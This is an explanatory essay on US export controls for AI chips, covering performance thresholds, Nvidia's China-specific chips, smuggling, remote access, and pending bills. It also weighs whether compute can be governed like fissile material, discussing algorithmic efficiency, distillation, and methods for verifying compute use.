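US export rules draw a line by performance, since chips for civilian and military use look the same. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

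The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster with shorter numbers. Nvidia's H200, for example, can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 15,832, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting a different bit length. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, assuming the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, but TPP excludes that gain.

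| Nvidia chip or card | Main buyers | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory speed (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Data centres in China | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| RTX 4090 D | Gamers in China | about 588 | about 4,700 | 1,008 |
| A100 | Data centres | 624 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| RTX 4090 | Gamers | 660.6 | 5,285 | 1,008 |
| H200 | Data centres | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |

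If Condor's 500 trillion calculations per second used 32-bit numbers, which its processors handled best, the whole cluster would have had a TPP of about 16,000, roughly that of a single H200.

Since 2023, the controls have covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Lower limits apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The controls cover these chips from a TPP of 2,400 if their density is at least 1.6, and from 1,600 if it is at least 3.2. Without a density rule, a manufacturer could replace one large chip with several small ones that each stayed below the limit.

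The distinction between data-centre and consumer chips depends on the maker's plans and advertising as much as on the hardware. Nvidia's L40 data-centre card and its RTX 4090 gaming card contain the same basic chip. The RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022, has a higher total processing performance (TPP) than the A100, Nvidia's best data-centre chip of 2020. As consumer chips improve, a fixed performance limit therefore covers more of them.

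Gaming cards are still much less useful than data-centre chips for large AI models. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, compared with 141 GB on the H200, and it lacks the fast connections that let many data-centre chips work as one machine. TPP doesn't measure memory or the connections between chips.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips running at 600 GB a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but had connections of 400 GB a second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 (the H200's predecessor) with slower connections, for the same purpose.

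In October 2023 the government dropped the connection speed test and added one for performance density, which brought both products under the controls. It also extended its licence requirements for chipmaking equipment, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, below 3.2. For gamers, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D by switching off about a tenth of the RTX 4090's processing cores, which lowered the TPP from just above 4,800 to just below.

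The H20 has only 15% of the H200's TPP, but it is much closer to the H200 at running a finished model. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. With one user and a model that reads all its weights each time, this sets a maximum speed:

word parts per second = memory speed / size of the weights

With a model that has 70 GB of weights, an H20 can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for one user, and an H200 about 69. The gap is wider when serving many users at once, because that depends more on arithmetic speed, but the H20 was still a valuable chip that the performance limits did not cover.

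The US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it reversed course and said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### Worldwide licensing, then case-by-case sales

By 2025 the US government also worried that chips were reaching China through other countries. In January, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the weights of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Close allies received broad exemptions, while most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import.

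Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's requirements, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This created confusion about a separate requirement, in place since 2023, that exporters get a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that the licence requirement predated the abandoned rule and still applied.

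Meanwhile the government had loosened its policy on direct sales to China. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials review applications to sell chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American customers, testing by an independent American laboratory, and checks on who will use the chips, including remotely. The rule covers chips with a memory speed below 6,500 GB a second and a TPP below 21,000, which is more than four times the level at which the controls begin.

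Checking buyers is difficult. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December, although it had made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the latest quarter.

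### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules.

Trade statistics offer one way to estimate the scale of smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a study by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024–25. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. If a server with eight chips costs about $300,000, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 85,000 chips. Two countries' records of the same trade often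 differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced other routes. Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers pointed to purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

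*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher estimate. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of power use. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s. The Malaysian figure covers only one route over two years, which explains part of the difference. Still, the range is so wide that nobody outside the trade can know the total with much confidence.

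### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries and used them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so for years the export rules often allowed this. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Megaspeed is also suspected of smuggling some chips into China.

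Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites the South China Morning Post and estimates that China remotely uses foreign capacity equivalent to one million H100s in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast came out in October 2026, just before the United States restricted the practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of compute. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H200s, far below the tens of thousands of chips used to train a leading model.

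A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres. To prevent this, the rule adds up the capacity of sites that share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Renting from unconnected sites might still work for serving customers, but it would be much less useful for training one model, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results.

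Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had stopped defending a year and a half earlier.

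Under one exemption, data centres can serve Chinese companies without a licence if the chips run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. The government considers these systems less of a security threat. But the same chips could be used to train a model instead, so enforcing the exemption requires checking what software is running, which a performance limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

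### Chinese production

In 2025 Chinese manufacturers had 41% of China's AI server market, according to Mills, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Chinese chips are generally slower than Nvidia's best, so their share of the country's computing power was probably smaller than their share of the market.

China has more trouble manufacturing AI chips than designing them. Huawei, its leading AI chip company, has struggled to get enough chips made. The most advanced factories use lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Netherlands has not allowed their sale to China. Chinese factories can partly make up for this by using older machines to print a layer in several steps, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States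 put under export control in December 2024.

Huawei got around the manufacturing problem for a time through an intermediary that ordered chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. Some of those chips ended up in Huawei products. In January 2025 the United States responded by requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The November 2026 rule tightened those checks again.

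### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress block licences for other advanced chips within 30 days. It also covers remote access.
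- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, giving allied governments 150 days to bring in matching rules.

Chips can be tracked because they are physical objects that usually sit in data centres with network connections. Nvidia has announced that customers outside the United States who rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for government audits. A smuggler could disconnect a server or tamper with the software, but a missing chip would at least prompt questions.

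China objected to the bills in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the plan to put the bills in the defence act as an escalation of the US-China technology rivalry.

### The case for the controls and the case against

The US government argues that China could use advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Since the same chips can do civilian work, officials can't block only the military uses. Supporters of the controls therefore want to limit the total compute available to Chinese companies, many of which could share their models or data centres with the army.

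Export controls suit chips better than software because smugglers can't copy chips. To add computing power, they have to keep buying more, and each shipment risks discovery. Chinese companies' efforts to get American chips also suggest that domestic ones are not yet a full substitute.

Critics can reply that the army is the customer least likely to go without chips. Two servers with eight H200s each have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights, so an intelligence unit could run one of the largest open models on two smuggled servers. Enforcement could not plausibly stop every shipment that small. Most buyers that need tens of thousands of chips are commercial companies, so the controls mostly hurt them and their customers.

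Another objection is that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors by guaranteeing them customers. Nvidia has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese developers keep building on American technology. The fall in Nvidia's market share fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022 and has sometimes discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products. Selling more chips might delay the switch to Chinese chips, but it would also give China more compute in the meantime.

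The controls also burden other countries. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil now need American permission for chips they may want for hospitals or universities, and the Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Their governments have less reason to help with enforcement if the rules keep changing. Within four months, the H20 went from unrestricted to restricted, and then to licensed sales.

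The evidence supports using the controls to make large amounts of compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but not to keep particular chips out of military hands. Rented chips matter as much as smuggled ones for limiting compute, and access to them is easier to cut off. If the United States persuades a data centre in Malaysia to end a contract with a Chinese customer, the customer loses the chips at once, whereas a server that has already reached China will probably keep working for years.

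## Whether compute plays the role of fissile material

Export controls on AI chips follow an idea from nuclear policy. A country without enriched uranium or plutonium can't build a nuclear bomb, however much its scientists know, so governments guard the material more closely than the knowledge. Many people who work on AI policy hope compute can play the same role, because data and algorithms are much easier to copy.

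If compute is comparable to fissile material, governments could draw on half a century of experience with nuclear safeguards. Otherwise, they would learn much less from counting chips than they do from measuring uranium.

### The case for the comparison

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out the comparison in detail, gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Only a few companies can make the chips.

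Chips look even easier to control than nuclear technology by the last of these measures. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has six to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, which offers peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. Under the agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

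In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI chips now have a strategic importance similar to that of uranium in the nuclear age. They want governments to track high-end chips at all times by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using chips that report their own location. Their aim is narrower than Belfield's, since they mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They expect the major powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one country dominance. Besides controlling chips, they want governments to protect model weights from theft and companies to build safeguards against misuse.

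### The case against

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, that it has no input as easy to withhold as fissile material, and that its strategic value increases gradually.

AI's generality matters mostly because it makes restrictions more harmful to the countries they target. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country that wants it can buy fuel without owning an enrichment plant. AI is useful in almost every industry, so a country that can't get chips loses much more. It could pay for access to a model that runs abroad, which is roughly like buying reactor fuel. But the sudden shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly foreign customers can lose that access.

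The article's second objection is that chips are hard to withhold. It cites large-scale smuggling to China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make comparable chips. Both points are fair, but the article exaggerates the contrast with nuclear technology, which it says depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin. The ability to enrich it is scarce, but that has leaked too, as when Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Small leaks also matter less for training a leading model than for building a bomb, since a few hundred smuggled chips are far too few, while 25 kg of uranium-235 could be enough.

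The objection about strategic value is the hardest to answer. Even a crude nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, so non-proliferation has the clear goal of keeping the number of countries with bombs as low as possible. AI has no such dividing line, because nearly every country already has some AI and a better model is usually worth somewhat more than a slightly worse one. Controls can therefore only affect how far behind a country is.

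The objection may not apply to some abilities. If a model could reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, a terrorist would have little use for a better one. But the objection holds for most military and commercial purposes, and supporters of chip controls partly accept it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that these policies may influence when and to whom an ability becomes available, but not whether it does. AI Frontiers also accepts that export controls can provide more time. The two sides disagree more about whether nuclear institutions are a good model for chip controls than about what the controls can do.

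### Matching the two processes

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails, because the differences show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Comparing the steps in each process makes these differences easier to find.

| Making weapons-grade uranium | Training an AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Training data | Developers can copy data, and training doesn't use it up |
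| Centrifuge | AI chip | A chip can do many unrelated jobs |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | Several data centres can share one training run |
| Separative work units | Operations | The number needed for a given result keeps falling |
| Enriched uranium | Model weights | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the common comparison of chips to uranium is inexact. Chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, so a single chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

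This correction affects what inspectors can check. IAEA inspectors look at centrifuges, but they rely mainly on measuring uranium as it enters and leaves a plant. In AI, the model weights correspond to the enriched uranium. A copy of the weights can leave a data centre without reducing what is there, so inspectors would have no balance to check and would have to rely on inspecting the machinery alone.

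The machinery does at least permit a calculation like the one for separative work:

operations = chips × top speed per second × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H200 can do at most about 989.5 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At that rate, one H200 does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,500 H200s.

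### Necessity and grade

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material. Every AI model needs compute, but the amount varies enormously, and some military systems, such as self-guiding drones, need very little. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this and recommends that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. Compute controls therefore target only the largest models.

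Uranium also comes in grades that indicate its likely use, but compute does not, because the same operations can train a model for a hospital or an army.

Lawmakers have used the total number of operations in training as a rough substitute for testing the model itself. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, which Belfield gives as 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These thresholds measure the work that went into a model, which is like regulating uranium by the separative work used to enrich it without testing the uranium.

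AI companies have recently discussed a measure of the product itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before post-training. Companies would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and discussing the measure's drawbacks.

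Pretraining loss is closer to the grade of fissile material than a count of operations is, because it depends on what the training achieved. But it doesn't measure what a model learns in post-training, which produced most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement in hacking over Kimi K3. If the two models share their pretraining, they have the same pretraining loss. A low loss also wouldn't show whether anyone planned to use a model for harm.

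### How much compute is enough

The IAEA's significant quantities stay nearly constant, but the compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, then assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*

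Here *k* measures how much a model improves with more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the number of operations needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Among the leading models, the researchers found a *k* of 0.168 and a yearly rise in *b* of 0.297, which gives a factor of e^1.77, or roughly 6.

The table applies this rate to a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today. It counts H200s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, and assumes that each uses 1.4 kilowatts in all.

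| Years from now | Operations for the same result | H200s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.6 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

After three years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 216. If the separative work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium fell by the same factor, it would drop from 5,400 units to 25, which a workshop with a few centrifuges could supply.

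The change also undermines fixed legal limits. In a little over two years, a training run that needs 32,500 chips today would fit under the American limit of about 758 H200s on remote access for Chinese companies. It would also be much harder to find, because a 45-megawatt power supply is conspicuous, while 0.2 megawatts is about what a large supermarket uses.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two families suggest a fourfold or fivefold gain a year, and the third suggests a 20-fold gain. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. The method also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which the researchers had too little data to test. If the gain were threefold a year, reaching the same result would still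 take about 1,200 H200s after three years. If it were ninefold, the paper's central estimate for the most efficient models rather than the most able ones, it would take about 45.

More recent evidence suggests that the gains have continued. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and would have fallen below the threshold in the revoked American order.

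Those figures also count against one of Belfield's assumptions. In 2024 he considered it possible that the largest training runs would grow from 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030. At a steady growth rate, leading models in 2026 would have used about 10²⁷ operations. Other companies may have used more compute than Anthropic, so this evidence isn't conclusive. But Belfield wrote that large algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling.

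AI may also be speeding up the search for better algorithms. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Faster improvement can also come from more compute, so it doesn't necessarily mean greater efficiency, but it gives little reason to expect the sixfold rate to slow down soon.

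### Why large amounts of compute still matter

Better algorithms help developers with many chips as well as those with few. In three years, 150 chips might match what 32,500 can do today, but by then 32,500 chips could train a much better model. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone raise a model's score by about 0.3 units a year, while the leading models have been gaining 0.55. At those rates, a developer whose compute never grew would keep improving, but at little more than half the speed of the leaders.

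Controls on compute matter for competition between major powers, but they offer less protection against a criminal who only needs a model good enough to break into a poorly defended hospital. Against such a criminal, the benefit of controls depends on what others do with the delay, such as using better models to repair the hospital's software first.

Compute also limits how widely an army or company can use a model it already has. An intelligence unit could run Kimi K3 on two servers, but giving AI agents to an entire workforce takes far more chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. In this respect compute is more like electricity or steel than fissile material, because having twice as much lets a country do roughly twice as much.

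Research needs compute too, because people discover better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The number of operations in a model's final training run doesn't include the earlier experiments, so a small final run doesn't mean a company with few chips could have produced the same model.

The best evidence that compute still limits developers comes from China. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the new American rule on remote access could delay it until early 2027 or later.

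These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, which goes further than the licensing rule does on paper. They are plausible, though, and doubling the interval would be substantial. But the delay would still be a matter of months, whereas a country that loses its only source of fissile material can't build a bomb until it finds another.

Z.AI's response also shows the limits of such pressure. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights). The company said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI partly made up for a shortage of compute with a better algorithm.

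### Getting the result without the compute

AI developers can partly copy a stronger model through distillation, whereas nobody can make weapons-grade uranium by studying a sample of someone else's. In distillation, a developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and uses the answers as training examples. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the compute that made those answers good, so the new developer gets part of the benefit for much less money.

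Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that Chinese developers' growing use of distillation could weaken American chip controls. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their sixfold efficiency estimate.

Distillation depends on access to the stronger model, which its owner can restrict. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to block the practice, and one of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government's limits on chips and American companies' measures against distillation. Because both began to have an effect at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the delay each is causing.

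Someone who downloads an open-weight model skips training, the most expensive step, and needs only enough chips to run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls this a significant limit of the nuclear analogy. Knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs fissile material.

How much this weakens chip controls depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Several recent estimates agree fairly well:

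- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cited an average of four months on an index by the research group Epoch AI.
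- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in hacking ability. The best open-weight model on that measure was Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

A country with no training chips could therefore have a model roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, if it had enough hardware to run the model. These estimates compare models that companies have released, so the gap to the best unreleased models is probably longer.

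The lag also helps to answer a reasonable objection to the quantity test, which is that a more efficient algorithm only helps people who know about it, and companies keep many of their methods secret. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from its public assessment, because that evidence could have helped other AI developers move faster. But other developers catch up within months by discovering similar methods, distilling models or hearing about the methods. Hatz recounts a historical parallel from the philosopher Toby Ord: Soviet spies learned key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security.

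Chip controls could lengthen the lag, since some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that rely partly on American chips. If Moonshot released models half as often, people who download them would wait longer for each improvement. They would still have alternatives such as Amazon's Ergo, which chip controls on China don't affect. Limiting the spread of abilities through open weights would also require rules on what American companies may publish.

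### What inspectors could learn from chips

Nuclear material gives off radiation, which helps customs officers find it and inspectors identify it. Chips don't, so they are harder to detect at a border. Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much power and give off heat that infrared cameras can pick up. But as Ansari notes, an observer can't tell AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling by power use alone, and nobody has published an estimate of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

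*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start with existing methods, such as counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

Later chips could also prove their location remotely. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, signing each reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, because another device could then send the replies.

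Knowing where the chips are isn't enough. A stock of uranium that stays sealed in its cylinders can't become a weapon, whereas a chip can do its work without moving and is ready for the next job as soon as it finishes. Inspectors would have to account for the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting, and it resembles the IAEA's "material unaccounted for":

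unverified chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours with a confirmed use

Inspectors could confirm how compute was used by repeating a sample of the declared computations and checking that the results match. Both sides would have to trust the data centre where the inspectors did this, since the computations might reveal military or commercial secrets.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H200s and inspectors confirm 95% of their use over 90 days. The remaining 5% is about 1.1 million chip-hours, equivalent to 500 chips running the whole time. That is about 1/65 of what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs today, so the inspectors could rule one out at that site. In three years, at the sixfold rate, the same unverified 5% would be enough to produce the result of such a run three times over, so confirming 95% of use would no longer rule it out.

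A developer could also spread a training run over many sites. One proposed defence is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the constant exchange of results that efficient training requires. This restriction is promising because it separates two uses of the same chip without requiring inspectors to read any code. However, 128 chips is close to the 150 that might be enough in three years.

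Other methods would classify what the chips are doing. According to Ansari, software in one set of tests recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested whether an operator could disguise training as something else.

A meter inside each chip would give better evidence. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits would take up less than 1% of a chip's area, and each would stop working after an authorised number of operations. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty, including such meters, were the least developed. By one estimate he cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Chinese companies may be making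 more of their own advanced chips by then.

The record of nuclear inspections is somewhat encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties had no known major failures, although earlier and weaker ones repeatedly missed secret facilities. Because all of the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones, he recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they later agreed to. He also estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres could be similar to or lower than that of nuclear inspections. His argument covers training with very large numbers of specialised chips, so it becomes less relevant as fewer chips are needed to produce a dangerous ability.

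Even a perfect meter would show only how much computing took place. Combined with other methods, it might show that a data centre had stayed below an agreed limit, or that its chips had been used to answer requests instead of training a model. It could not show whether a biology model was meant for designing medicines or toxins. Anthropic's classifiers have difficulty distinguishing these purposes even with access to what users type.

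Governments could learn more by testing the finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure hardware that could confirm, without exposing the weights, that the tested model is the one its owner uses. Such a test could show that a model is good at finding software flaws, but both a software company and a military hacking unit would want that ability. By contrast, there are only a few civilian explanations for uranium enriched to 90%, and IAEA inspectors can check each of them.
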